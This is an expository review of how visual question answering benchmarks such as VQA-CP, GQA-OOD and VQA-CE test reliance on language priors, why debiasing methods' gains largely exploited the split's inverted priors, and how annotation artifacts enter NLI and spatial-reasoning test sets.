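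As a result, a model trained on VQA-CP v2 learns from more predictable data than one trained on VQA v2. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* includes a baseline that picks answers at random, weighted by how often each one appeared in training for that question type. It scored 32.0% on VQA v2 but 37.6% on questions held out from the VQA-CP v2 training set. When all the training answers for a question type are "no", there are no counterexamples, and the signal for learning the core feature fades toward zero. VQA-CP is therefore a harsher test than one that kept the VQA v2 training set and changed only the test questions.

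### The 2018 results

Agrawal and colleagues trained each model separately on VQA v2 and on VQA-CP v2, whose training sets are almost the same size. SAN (Stacked Attention Networks) uses the question to set how heavily it weights each region of the image. NMN (Neural Module Networks) builds a network for each question from smaller ones, such as one that detects dogs and one that counts them.

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | Points lost |
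|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the type | 32.06% | 8.76% | 23.30 |
| Question-only network | 43.01% | 15.95% | 27.06 |
| Similar network with the image | 51.61% | 19.73% | 31.88 |
| NMN | 51.62% | 27.47% | 24.15 |
| SAN | 52.02% | 24.96% | 27.06 |
| MCB | 59.71% | 36.33% | 23.38 |

The prior-only guess in the first row did not fall to zero because the ten people who answered each question sometimes disagreed. An answer earns full credit if at least three of them gave it, and partial credit if one or two did. If seven people called a dog black and three called it gray, the question belongs to the "black" group, but a guess of "gray" also earns full credit.

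The yes/no questions provide the clearest evidence that the models had learned a shortcut. SAN scored 38.4% on them and MCB 41.0%, although random guessing would score about 50%. A model that simply could not interpret the images would also score about 50%, so something must have misled these models, probably the training prior. On questions with answers other than yes, no or a number, MCB lost only 11 points, while SAN lost 22. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that more powerful visual processing may protect a model from the largest drops.

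SAN also went from 0.4 points ahead of NMN on VQA v2 to 2.5 points behind it on VQA-CP v2. The margins are small, and SAN's score varied between 22.7% and 26.1% when Agrawal and colleagues repeated the split with different random seeds. But the same reversal occurred between VQA v1 and VQA-CP v1, so it is probably not an accident of one split. A ranking based on the ordinary test may therefore favor models that make better use of the priors.

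Stronger models raised both scores without closing the gap. *MUTANT* (Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) lists scores of 63.5% on VQA v2 and 39.7% on VQA-CP v2 for UpDn, a 2018 attention model. LXMERT, a later model pretrained on images and text, scored 74.2% and 46.2%, a drop of 28 points, slightly more than SAN's.

### Why the question-only network falls too

The question-only network, which receives no image, lost 27 points. It can learn only which answers go with which wordings, and the new split makes much of that knowledge wrong. It still did better than the prior-only guess, probably because it processes the whole question and can apply some of what it learns about one question type to another.

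The question-only network's fall shows that a drop on VQA-CP does not directly measure how little a model uses the image. SAN lost the same 27.06 points, so it led that network by 9.0 points on both datasets. MCB's lead grew from 16.7 to 20.4 points, while the lead of the simplest network with an image shrank from 8.6 to 3.8. These leads are only rough vision-blind gaps, because SAN and MCB differ from the question-only network in more than having the image. Still, they suggest that SAN lost mainly the points that the priors had supplied, and that the image contributed about as much as before.

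### GVQA

Agrawal and colleagues also designed a model, Grounded Visual Question Answering (GVQA), to rely less on the priors. They reasoned that a question specifies both what to look for in the image and what kind of answer to give. Most models learn the two together, so while learning to answer a question about a plate's color with a color, they also learn that plates are usually white. GVQA uses a separate component for each.

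Given "What color is the dog?", one component of GVQA locates the dog and lists what it recognizes there, such as "black", "dog" and "furry". This component receives the question without the opening words, so it cannot associate "What color is the" with "white". Another component receives the whole question but predicts only which of 50 clusters of similar answers the answer belongs to, in this case colors. GVQA combines the two outputs and returns "black", the recognized concept that fits the cluster.

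GVQA handles yes/no questions differently. For "Is the person wearing shorts?", it extracts the word "shorts" and checks whether it recognizes shorts on the person. This check does not depend on how the question begins, so GVQA should be less affected by training data in which every "Is there a" question had the answer "no".

GVQA uses SAN's method of attending to the image, so SAN is the natural comparison. GVQA scored 31.3% on VQA-CP v2, against SAN's 25.0%, and led by an average of 7.1 points across four versions of the split. Nearly all of the gain came from yes/no questions, where GVQA scored 58.0% and SAN 38.4%. On questions like the one about the dog, whose answers are not yes, no or a number, GVQA scored 22.1% and SAN 21.7%. Separating the color of the dog from the category "color" therefore made little difference to accuracy.

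An experiment on VQA-CP v1 supports this reading. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced the component that extracts words such as "shorts" with an ordinary network that processes the question, accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 64.7% to 36.0%, close to SAN's 35.3%.

GVQA was also less accurate than SAN on VQA v2, at 48.2% against 52.0%, as expected on a test where the priors SAN can use improve accuracy. MCB, which has no special mechanism to guard against priors, still beat GVQA on VQA-CP v2. In *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018) called GVQA complicated and noted that its parts need to be trained in sequence. They proposed a simpler method that could be added to existing models.

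### What the test assumes

Agrawal and colleagues take the drops as further evidence that VQA models rely on priors and use the image too little. They think it reasonable to expect a model that answers from the image to recognize black in the test, even if "white" was the most common training answer. Ramakrishnan and colleagues add that the images still contain all the information needed to answer the questions.

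This inference assumes that the image settles the answer, so a model that uses the image should not be affected by which answer was common in training. That is reasonable if the dog is clearly black. But if the picture is dark or the dog is small, a model that uses the image well may still do better on in-distribution data by also using the prior. Suppose "white" was 50 times as common as "black" in training, and the visual evidence is 20 times as likely if the dog is black as if it is white. By Bayes' rule, the odds are 50 to 20, or 2.5 to 1, in favor of "white". "White" is then the best answer on an in-distribution test but the wrong one on VQA-CP, even though the model used the image in both cases.

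The correct answers in the VQA-CP test set rarely or never appear with the same question type in training, so a model that strictly followed the training prior would never give them, however clear the picture. Real models follow the prior less strictly. MCB got 40.6% on questions whose answers are not yes, no or a number, so it could often give an answer it had rarely or never seen with that question type.

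In *Loss re-scaling VQA*, Guo, Nie and colleagues (2020) offer another explanation of the failures. They treat each answer as a class and argue that models neglect answers that are rare within a question type, as classifiers often neglect rare classes. To test this, they examined a trained UpDn model's mistakes on the training questions. The loss was small when the model gave a common answer in place of a rare one, and much larger for the reverse mistake. Training therefore did little to correct the mistakes that follow the prior. Giving rare answers more weight in the loss improved results on VQA-CP for the models they tried.

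On this account, a model may fail because it had too few examples of an answer, rather than because it ignores the image. This is still a training failure under Brown and colleagues' definition. A drop in accuracy combines the lost benefit of the priors, the stronger bias in the new training set and any failure to use the image. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal benchmarks, therefore overstates what the drops show when it says they "directly reveal the extent of shortcut learning".

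*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* reports a cleaner comparison, in which the same standard attention model, trained on VQA-CP v2, is tested on both kinds of question.

| Question type | Held-out training questions | VQA-CP v2 test |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 79.5% | 43.0% |
| Number | 49.6% | 12.2% |
| Other | 55.7% | 44.0% |
| All | 64.7% | 38.8% |

The 26-point drop is good evidence of a training failure, since the same model did well where the training priors held. The drop was much larger on yes/no and number questions than on the rest, so the overall figure overstates how much worse the model did on questions with many possible answers.

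A good score on VQA-CP is harder to interpret, because many later methods used the known difference between the training and test priors. The test also covers only the link between question type and answer. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022) notes that it cannot identify other shortcuts, such as a link between an object in the image and an answer. A model's score on VQA-CP also does not show whether another test set is sound.

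VQA-CP also depends on control over the training data, which is difficult with current models. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022), in *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, observe that it is hard to say what counts as out-of-distribution for a model pretrained on massive amounts of data. Newer tests instead use questions for which the linguistic prior and the image point to different answers. *VTK-Bench* (2026) lists two of these tests, VLind-Bench and ViLP, alongside VQA-CP. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026), a study of five vision-language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, found that a strong linguistic prior could still override the benefit of visual evidence.

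## Did higher scores on VQA-CP mean that models had learned to look?

UpDn, a standard attention model with no protection against answer priors, scores about 40% on VQA-CP v2. By 2020, changes to its training had raised its score to 59%. Little of the improvement seems to have come from better use of the image. Many of the new methods steered models away from answers that were common in training, which raises scores on VQA-CP even when a model ignores the image.

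### The main kinds of method

Many of the methods attach a question-only branch to the model during training, a small network that tries to answer each question without the image. Its successes show where the priors are strong. In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' method, the branch learns to answer from the model's encoding of the question, the list of numbers that represents the question inside the model. Training adjusts that encoding to make the branch fail, while the full model still has to answer correctly. If this pressure is too strong, the encoding loses even the information that a "What color" question needs a color as its answer. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore also reward the model for being more certain with the image than the branch is without it.

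Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, keep the question-only branch at test time. They argue that a prior has a useful part, such as knowing that "what color" calls for a color, and a harmful part, such as tying bananas to yellow. Their method, CF-VQA, scores each answer using the question and the image, subtracts the answer's score from the question alone, and picks the answer with the largest difference. They call this counterfactual inference because the subtracted score estimates how the model would have answered without the image.

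Other methods change the training examples. *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2020) describes CSS, which hides important objects in the image or important words in the question, assigns the altered example a new answer, and trains the model on both versions. HINT and SCR use human guidance about which parts of an image matter for a question, and train the model so that its answer depends most on those parts.

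### How RUBi works

RUBi, a method from Cadene and colleagues, uses a question-only branch to change how much the model learns from each example. The branch produces a mask, which gives every possible answer a number between 0 and 1. During training, RUBi multiplies the model's score for each answer by that number before calculating the loss.

Cadene and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What color is the banana?" Most bananas in the training data are yellow, so the mask is 0.8 for "yellow" and lower for "green" and "white".

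- If the picture shows a yellow banana, the model alone gives "yellow" a probability of 0.8, for a loss of −log(0.8), or 0.22. The mask raises the probability to 0.94 and cuts the loss to 0.06.
- If the picture shows a green banana, the loss without the mask is 0.69, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5 for "green". The mask lowers that probability to about 0.3 and raises the loss to 1.20.

Masking lowers the training signal, which is one minus the probability of the right answer, from 0.20 to 0.06 for the yellow banana and raises it from 0.50 to 0.70 for the green one, so RUBi gives counterexamples more influence. Cadene and colleagues discard the branch after training and use the model alone.

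Removing the branch may leave the model biased against "yellow". It has learned to give right answers in combination with a mask that favors "yellow", and it can compensate by scoring "yellow" lower than the image warrants. It would still do this without the mask.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, observed this kind of overcorrection in a related method, which multiplies the model's probabilities during training by those of a bias-only model that sees only the cue. They tested the method on language inference with three possible answers and an artificial cue. When the cue was random, an unbiased model would give the answer the cue suggested an average probability of 33%. The trained model gave that answer 22.5%, because it had learned to cancel out the bias-only model's contribution.

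Their remedy, Learned-Mixin, lets the model decide how far to trust the bias-only model on each example x:

combined probabilities = softmax(log p + g(x) log b).

Here p is the model's probabilities, b is those of the bias-only model, and g(x) is a learned weight that cannot be negative. In the same test, this brought the average probability to 34.5%, close to the unbiased value. The weight can shrink to zero, and the model may then learn the bias itself. A version called Learned-Mixin+H adds a penalty to discourage this. On VQA-CP v2, Clark and colleagues raised accuracy from 39.2% to 48.7% with Learned-Mixin and to 52.1% with the penalty. Their bias-only model received the question type, the same label Agrawal and colleagues had used to make the split.

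Niu and colleagues list results by type of answer for these methods, all applied to UpDn.

| Method | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 39.7% | 42.3% | 11.9% | 46.1% |
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues | 41.2% | 65.5% | 15.5% | 35.5% |
| RUBi | 44.2% | 67.1% | 17.5% | 39.6% |
| HINT | 46.7% | 67.3% | 10.6% | 45.9% |
| SCR | 49.5% | 72.4% | 10.9% | 48.0% |
| CF-VQA | 49.7% | 74.8% | 18.5% | 45.2% |
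| Learned-Mixin+H | 52.0% | 72.6% | 31.1% | 47.0% |

Every method gained at least 23 points on yes/no questions. On "other" questions, whose answers are not yes, no or a number, the changes ranged from a loss of 10.6 points to a gain of 2.0. A model that had learned to look should also do better on questions about colors and objects. But this pattern alone does not show that the gains were false, because UpDn scored below chance on yes/no questions, which left more room for improvement on them.

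### Guessing the opposite of the training prior

VQA-CP is built so that answers that are common for a question type in the training set are rare for that type in the test set, and vice versa. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* describes the two distributions as roughly inverse and measures how much a method can raise its score by exploiting this relationship alone.

The simplest baseline counts how often each answer occurs with each question type in training, then guesses at random, giving each answer a probability inversely proportional to its frequency for that type. If 90% of the training answers for a type are "no" and 10% are "yes", it guesses "yes" 90% of the time. It never guesses an answer that didn't occur with the type in training, so it can guess "yes" only if some of the training answers were "yes". These probably come from disagreements among the ten people who answered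 each question.

This baseline uses only the first few words of the question and ignores the image, yet it scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions, higher than any published method in the comparison. It scored 0.02% on the other questions because they have too many possible answers for random guessing to work.

A second baseline takes a trained UpDn model and removes its top answer, so it always outputs its second-ranked answer. The table compares both baselines with ordinary UpDn and a third method, the random-image regularizer. The in-distribution scores come from 8,000 questions held out from the VQA-CP training set.

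| Method | In-distribution | VQA-CP test | Yes/no | Number | Other | Retrained and tested on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 64.73% | 38.82% | 42.98% | 12.18% | 43.95% | 59.93% |
| Inverted random guessing | 24.35% | 31.81% | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% | 27.52% |
| UpDn, top answer masked | 30.90% | 40.61% | 82.44% | 27.63% | 22.26% | 31.84% |
| Random-image regularizer, λ = 5 | 59.28% | 51.15% | 75.06% | 24.30% | 45.99% | 59.22% |
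| Random-image regularizer, λ = 12 | 54.24% | 55.37% | 83.89% | 41.60% | 44.20% | 57.24% |

Masking the top answer nearly doubled the yes/no score while cutting in-distribution accuracy by more than half. Reversing the answers of the baseline in the table can't alone explain the yes/no gain, since those answers are right 43% of the time and reversing them would raise that to only about 57%. The paper follows common practice and reports each method at the stage of training with the best test accuracy, and the masked version probably does best when the model follows the prior more closely.

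The random-image regularizer resembles the published methods more closely. It pairs each training question with an image from another question and penalizes the model for giving the original answer a high score, since the image no longer supports it. Increasing the penalty's weight, λ, from 5 to 12 added 4.2 points on the VQA-CP test but lowered in-distribution accuracy by 5.0 points, and accuracy on the "other" questions fell. The model with the highest overall score was therefore not the best at answering open questions from the image.

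Judging from the scores by question type, about 29% of the test questions have yes/no answers, 15% have numbers and 56% have other answers. A hybrid that used inverted guessing on yes/no and number questions and ordinary UpDn on the rest would therefore score about 56% overall, while the best published method in the comparison scored 52%. The hybrid would be easy to build, because a simple classifier can identify the type of answer a question needs with more than 99% accuracy.

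VQA-CP was designed to expose a training failure, but it also has an evaluation failure. The inverse relation between the training and test priors is an artifact of how Agrawal and colleagues made the split, and a rule that uses only the question type can exploit it. Unlike the habit of answering "tennis", this shortcut does not come from the training data, which contains no evidence that common answers will become rare in the test set. It comes from researchers who know how the split works or who choose models by their test scores.

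### Three practices that hid the problem

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* criticizes three practices, the most direct of which is relying on knowledge of how the split was built. Some methods explicitly use the question type, and others weaken the link between question and answer in general. Many would need considerable rework if the bias came from another source, such as the objects in the image.

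Researchers also choose models on the test set. VQA-CP has no official validation set, the separate data normally used to compare settings and decide when to stop training. Clark and colleagues followed earlier work in choosing the strength of their penalty on the test set, which they acknowledged as "an important caveat". Researchers who do this end up selecting settings that happen to invert the prior, even if nobody intended the method to work that way.

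*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* measures the effect of this practice on a later benchmark. It compares SSL, which balances the training data through an additional task, with ordinary UpDn. When the researchers chose models on the shifted test sets, SSL scored 47.32% and UpDn 47.08%. When they chose models on in-distribution validation data, the ranking reversed, with SSL at 45.62% and UpDn at 46.80%.

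The remaining practice is to retrain a method on VQA v2 before checking its in-distribution accuracy. This tests a different copy of the model, trained on data with more evenly distributed answers. Inverting an even distribution changes little, so the check misses most of the loss in accuracy. With λ = 12, the random-image regularizer lost 10.5 points on the held-out VQA-CP questions but only 2.7 points after retraining on VQA v2.

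### Gains on open questions

Some methods did improve on the "other" questions, which are much harder to answer by exploiting the inverse priors. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* reports results for models trained and tested on these questions alone.

| Method | In-distribution, before and after | VQA-CP test, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Actively seeking, which retrieves additional data | 45.46% → 46.79% | 31.09% → 34.25% |
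| Gradient supervision, which learns from contrasting examples | 54.74% → 56.10% | 43.33% → 44.70% |
| Unshuffling, which trains across groups of examples | 54.74% → 53.98% | 43.33% → 48.06% |
| Random-image regularizer, λ = 2 | 59.14% → 57.52% | 45.96% → 47.85% |

The results for active seeking and gradient supervision are the most convincing, because both the test and in-distribution scores rose. Unshuffling raised the test score more but slightly lowered the in-distribution score. It works best on VQA-CP when it groups examples by question type, so its gain may depend on knowing which cue the split changes. All these improvements are much smaller than the overall gains on VQA-CP.

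According to the paper, VQA-CP is still a useful benchmark if researchers follow certain rules. They should test the same trained model on the shifted test set and on 8,000 held-out training questions, and concentrate on the "other" questions. They should also tune the baseline as carefully as the new method, repeat runs when differences are small, and check where an improvement comes from. VQA-CP has remained popular. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) calls its two versions "the main benchmark datasets for studying bias in VQA models".

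### Training on the wrong parts of the image

HINT and SCR train a model to depend on the image regions that people consider relevant, so they seemed to offer direct evidence that models had learned to look. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this by giving the methods the wrong regions. In one version they reversed the importance scores, so that the least relevant regions counted most. In others they assigned random scores, either fixed throughout training or redrawn on every pass through the data.

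| Guidance about regions | HINT, VQA-CP v2 test | SCR, VQA-CP v2 test |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% |

UpDn scored 40.1% without either method, so wrong guidance produced the full gain of eight or nine points. The versions with relevant, irrelevant and random guidance did not differ significantly. For each method, the version with relevant guidance matched the others on whether the answer was right or wrong for roughly 90% of the test questions. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularization, where the extra training objective keeps the model from fitting the training priors closely. Accuracy on the VQA-CP training set fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR, and both methods reduced accuracy on VQA v2.

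To check this explanation, they replaced the guidance with a penalty that pushes the model's scores for all answers, right or wrong, toward zero. The penalty contains no information about the image, but UpDn reached 48.9% when they applied it to a fixed 1% of the training data.

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* raises another possible source of the gains. Only some of the training questions have human attention annotations, and the answers to those questions are distributed more like the test answers. Training on that subset could therefore help even with random regions. This can't be the whole explanation, because Shrestha and colleagues still reached 48.2% when they applied the zero-score penalty to all the training data.

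Relevant guidance had some effect on where the models looked. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region that most influenced it was among the three most relevant. With relevant guidance, only 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of SCR's met this standard, though both shares were higher than with wrong guidance. Better grounding evidently did not raise accuracy in these tests.

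Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, defend the general approach. They point out that such training assumes the model's visual input contains the relevant information, but the automatically extracted features are often incomplete or wrong. Their experiments show that grounding methods can be much more effective when researchers correct for this. The negative results are therefore better evidence about the gains reported on VQA-CP than about whether teaching a model where to look can ever help.

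A model can improve on VQA-CP without seeing any images. In *An Empirical Study on the Language Modal in Visual Question Answering*, Peng, Wei and colleagues (2023) trained models on questions with the opening words moved to the end, such as "the flower what color is?". A question-only network trained this way improved from 21.4% to 27.8% on VQA-CP v2, and from 12.1% to 39.3% on its number questions. The researchers propose this training as a way to weaken language priors, and it may do that, but the question-only network's gains could not have come from learning to look at images.

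### Tests that keep the natural training data

Later benchmarks avoid the inverse priors by leaving the training data unchanged and scoring models on questions where common patterns fail. *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) introduced GQA-OOD, which is built from GQA, a dataset of automatically generated questions about real photographs. GQA-OOD groups questions by both type and subject, so "red" is a common answer in the group about the color of roses and a rare one in the group about the color of violets.

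GQA-OOD includes only groups with uneven answers. A group qualifies if the entropy of its answers, divided by the maximum value of log d for d different answers, is below 0.9. An answer counts as rare if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group. GQA-OOD also has a validation set with the same kind of shift, so researchers do not need to choose models on the test set.

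To check that accuracy on rare answers reveals bias, Kervadec and colleagues trained UpDn on a smoothed version of GQA and on the more biased original. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 60.7% and 59.8%, but accuracy on the rarest answers was 24.6% with the smoothed version and 18.3% with the original.

Methods that had raised scores on VQA-CP lowered them here. UpDn scored 42.1% on rare answers and 49.1% on common ones. RUBi reduced these figures to 35.7% and 40.8%, and Learned-Mixin to 32.2% and 35.9%. The gap between common and rare answers narrowed only because accuracy on common answers fell more. When Kervadec and colleagues kept RUBi's question-only branch at test time, accuracy on rare answers returned to 42.1%, the same as UpDn's. Removing what a model has learned about common answers therefore does not necessarily improve its accuracy on rare ones.

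They also tested a model that received the correct list of objects in each image instead of an object detector's output. Its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. This suggests that models rely on priors partly because their visual input is unreliable, which changing the loss does not fix.

Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, looked for shortcuts that use the image as well as the question. They searched the VQA v2 training set for rules that predict an answer from combinations of question words and detected objects. For example, when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket, the answer is "tennis" 98% of the time. They kept rules that matched roughly eight or more training examples and were right at least 30% of the time. This left about 1.12 million rules, roughly 90% of which combined words and objects.

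The VQA-CounterExamples (VQA-CE) benchmark consists of the 63,298 validation questions on which every matching rule gives the wrong answer. One question is what kind of sports field is in the background of a picture that also contains a racket, and the answer is "soccer". To avoid this kind of shortcut, a model has to find the part of the image that the question is about. Using the image is not enough, because the racket is also in it.

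UpDn scored 63.5% on the full validation set and 33.9% on the counterexamples. Part of that drop may reflect harder questions, since the selection favors unusual ones, but models can still be usefully compared with each other. The BLOCK model scored 0.4 points higher than UpDn overall but 1.0 point lower on the counterexamples, so its advantage came from questions that the rules can answer. None of the seven bias-reduction methods that Dancette and colleagues tested gained more than 0.5 points on the counterexamples. CSS combined with Learned-Mixin+H, which had reached 59.0% on VQA-CP, gained 0.45 points there and lost 10 points overall.

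VQA-VS, the benchmark from *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, tests nine kinds of cue separately, including the question type, a keyword, an object in the image, and combinations of these. For the keyword test, the researchers chose the word in each question most strongly associated with its answer, grouped questions by that word, and kept those with rare answers, much as in GQA-OOD. They randomly assigned 70% of the VQA v2 questions to training and kept separate in-distribution validation and test sets. Researchers can therefore compare the same model on the in-distribution test and all nine shifted tests, and choose its settings without seeing any shifted data.

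On the question-type test, the closest to VQA-CP, Learned-Mixin+H scored 33.4% and UpDn scored 32.4%. Learned-Mixin+H did slightly better than UpDn on two of the other eight tests and worse on six, and its in-distribution accuracy was 8.3 points lower. RUBi lowered its base model's score on the question-type test from 27.3% to 21.8%, even though question type is the cue its question-only branch should capture.

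The next table gives the points that each change gained or lost compared with the unmodified model in the same tests.

| Change | VQA-CP v2 | GQA-OOD, rare answers | VQA-CE, counterexamples | VQA-VS, average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUBi | +4.5 | −6.4 | −1.7 | −3.9 |
| Learned-Mixin+H | +12.3 | −9.9 | +0.4 | −1.0 |
| Learned-Mixin+H with CSS | +19.2 | Not tested | +0.5 | Not tested |
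| Random-image regularizer | +15.6 | Not tested | +0.5 | Not tested |
| SSL | +16.0 | Not tested | Not tested | −1.2 |
| LXMERT instead of UpDn | +5.6 | +7.7 | Not tested | +6.9 |

The comparisons are not perfectly matched. RUBi was tested on VQA-VS with a different base model, and Learned-Mixin+H was tested on GQA-OOD without its penalty because it worked better that way. The natural training sets are also less biased than the one in VQA-CP, so even a sound method would have less to correct. This could explain small gains, but not the drop in accuracy on rare answers.

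The pretrained model LXMERT is the only entry in the table that gained more than five points on every test it was tried on. VilBERT, another pretrained model, scored 5.3 points higher than UpDn on the VQA-CE counterexamples. But on VQA-CP, LXMERT ranked below Learned-Mixin+H and SSL, so a researcher relying on that benchmark would have preferred the methods that helped least on other tests. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* attributes LXMERT's advantage to better representations of images and text. Some of the advantage may also come from familiarity with similar questions, since LXMERT's pretraining included about 9 million pairs of images and text.

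Priors still influence models pretrained on a much larger scale. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* tested Gemma 3, a more recent vision-language model, and found that the link between a strong linguistic prior and wrong answers was no weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version than in the 4-billion-parameter version.

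## How do exploitable artifacts get into a test set?

The inverted answer priors in VQA-CP came from the procedure that split its questions into training and test sets. Artifacts can also enter earlier, when designers collect questions, choose scenes, combine sources or write answer options. Researchers usually detect them with a partial-input probe, a model that receives only part of the input. If the probe beats guessing, that part is enough to predict some of the answers.

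### Annotators' habits

The best-known cases come from natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely false, and "neutral" if it might be true. The premises in SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 such pairs, are photo captions. Crowd workers read a caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

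A model that reads only the hypothesis should do no better than always giving the most common label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the hypotheses. It labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, while the most common label made up 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied premises, it reached 53.9%, against 35.4% for the most common label.

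The clues came from the ways workers wrote sentences quickly. To contradict a caption, they often added a word such as "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any other activity. To write a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or cause the caption did not mention. To write an entailed one, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Length was also a clue, since about half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

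The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits. One example had the premise "Two dogs are running through a field". Its entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and its neutral sentence had puppies running "to catch a stick". "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Their network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. The table shows results for six of the ten datasets, including two on which the network did not.

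| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote one for each label | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI | Workers did the same for more varied texts | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SciTail | Statements made from science questions and answers | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| SICK | Rules that altered existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| SPR | Templates filled from linguistic annotations | 65.4% | 86.6% |
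| DPR | Sentences with a pronoun replaced by a right or wrong noun | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI as a proportion of the score from always guessing the most common label, but Poliak and colleagues found no general trend by how the datasets were built. No worker wrote the SPR hypotheses, yet the network beat the best published result on that dataset, 80.6%, without reading the premises. One SPR hypothesis states that a judge was aware of a dismissal, which is probably true regardless of the premise.

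The DPR result shows how much a probe's failure depends on the model used as the probe. One DPR hypothesis is "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient", and the incorrect version would be "People raise dogs because people are obedient". The 2018 network couldn't tell such sentences apart, but a current language model probably could without reading the premise, because it has learned more about dogs.

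Artifacts can carry over from one dataset to another. *AmericasNLI* (2021) tests inference in Indigenous languages of the Americas, using material that goes back to SNLI and MultiNLI. Its best hypothesis-only model scored 44.2% on a three-way choice, where random guessing would average about 33%. Removing the easy questions may not solve the problem, because it can create new artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed sentences.

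Models don't necessarily use an artifact just because the test set contains it. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) removed the premises from MultiNLI questions and tested models that had not been trained specifically on hypotheses alone. Three pretrained language models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, scored about 35%, the same as always choosing the most common label. An older type of network scored 45%. The paper interprets the lower scores as a sign that the pretrained models were unbiased, but a model could choose one label when the premise is missing and still rely on the word "never" when the premise is present.

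### Templates and skewed scenes

Writing questions from templates avoids the habits of individual writers, but the answers still follow whatever is common in the scenes. VSI-Bench takes object counts, positions and room sizes from annotated 3D scans of indoor spaces and inserts them into fixed question forms. More than half of its counting questions have an answer of 3 or fewer, according to Brown and colleagues, so a model can do well by always answering "2". The benchmark also gives partial credit for close answers, which raises the score of a fixed guess.

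The room-size questions have the same weakness. Most of the rooms are close to a typical size, about 17 square meters, so a model can estimate a room's size well without seeing it. Each answer may be accurate, but the test set has too few unusual rooms to show whether a model is measuring the room or guessing a typical size.

Some CV-Bench questions ask which of two objects in a photograph is closer to the camera. Books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that offer them, and a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 that offer one. This probably reflects how people furnish and photograph rooms, since bookcases stand against walls and books often lie on a table in the foreground. A model can learn the pattern from the names of the objects alone.

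Asking several questions about one scene can create another regularity. Some VSI-Bench questions ask in what order four objects first appear in a video. A clock comes last in all 50 correct answers that include one, and a ceiling light comes first in more than 80% of the answers that include one. If several questions come from one video, a probe can learn the order from some of them and use it on the others. Brown and colleagues found that their text-only probe did worse when they did not split a scene's questions between training and testing, mainly on these ordering questions. So part of the pattern is specific to particular videos, while the typical counts and object sizes hold across scenes.

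### Combining sources

When a designer builds a test from existing collections, the purpose of each collection shapes the test. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,548 yes/no questions about chest X-rays from three sources. One source, MS-CXR, consists of X-rays on which radiologists marked the location of a finding, so the finding is present in all 452 of its questions, and answering "yes" every time scores 100% on them.

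A medical language model that received only the questions scored 91.8% on this part, 4.5 points more than Gemma 4, the most accurate multimodal system on the full set. The text-only model strongly tended to answer "yes". On another part, where the correct answer was "yes" to 650 questions and "no" to 750, it scored 46.4%, less than the 53.6% it would have scored by always answering "no".

Balanced accuracy exposes this habit. It is the average of the accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" and the accuracy on those whose answer is "no", so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The text-only model scored 49.4% on all the questions about whether a finding is present.

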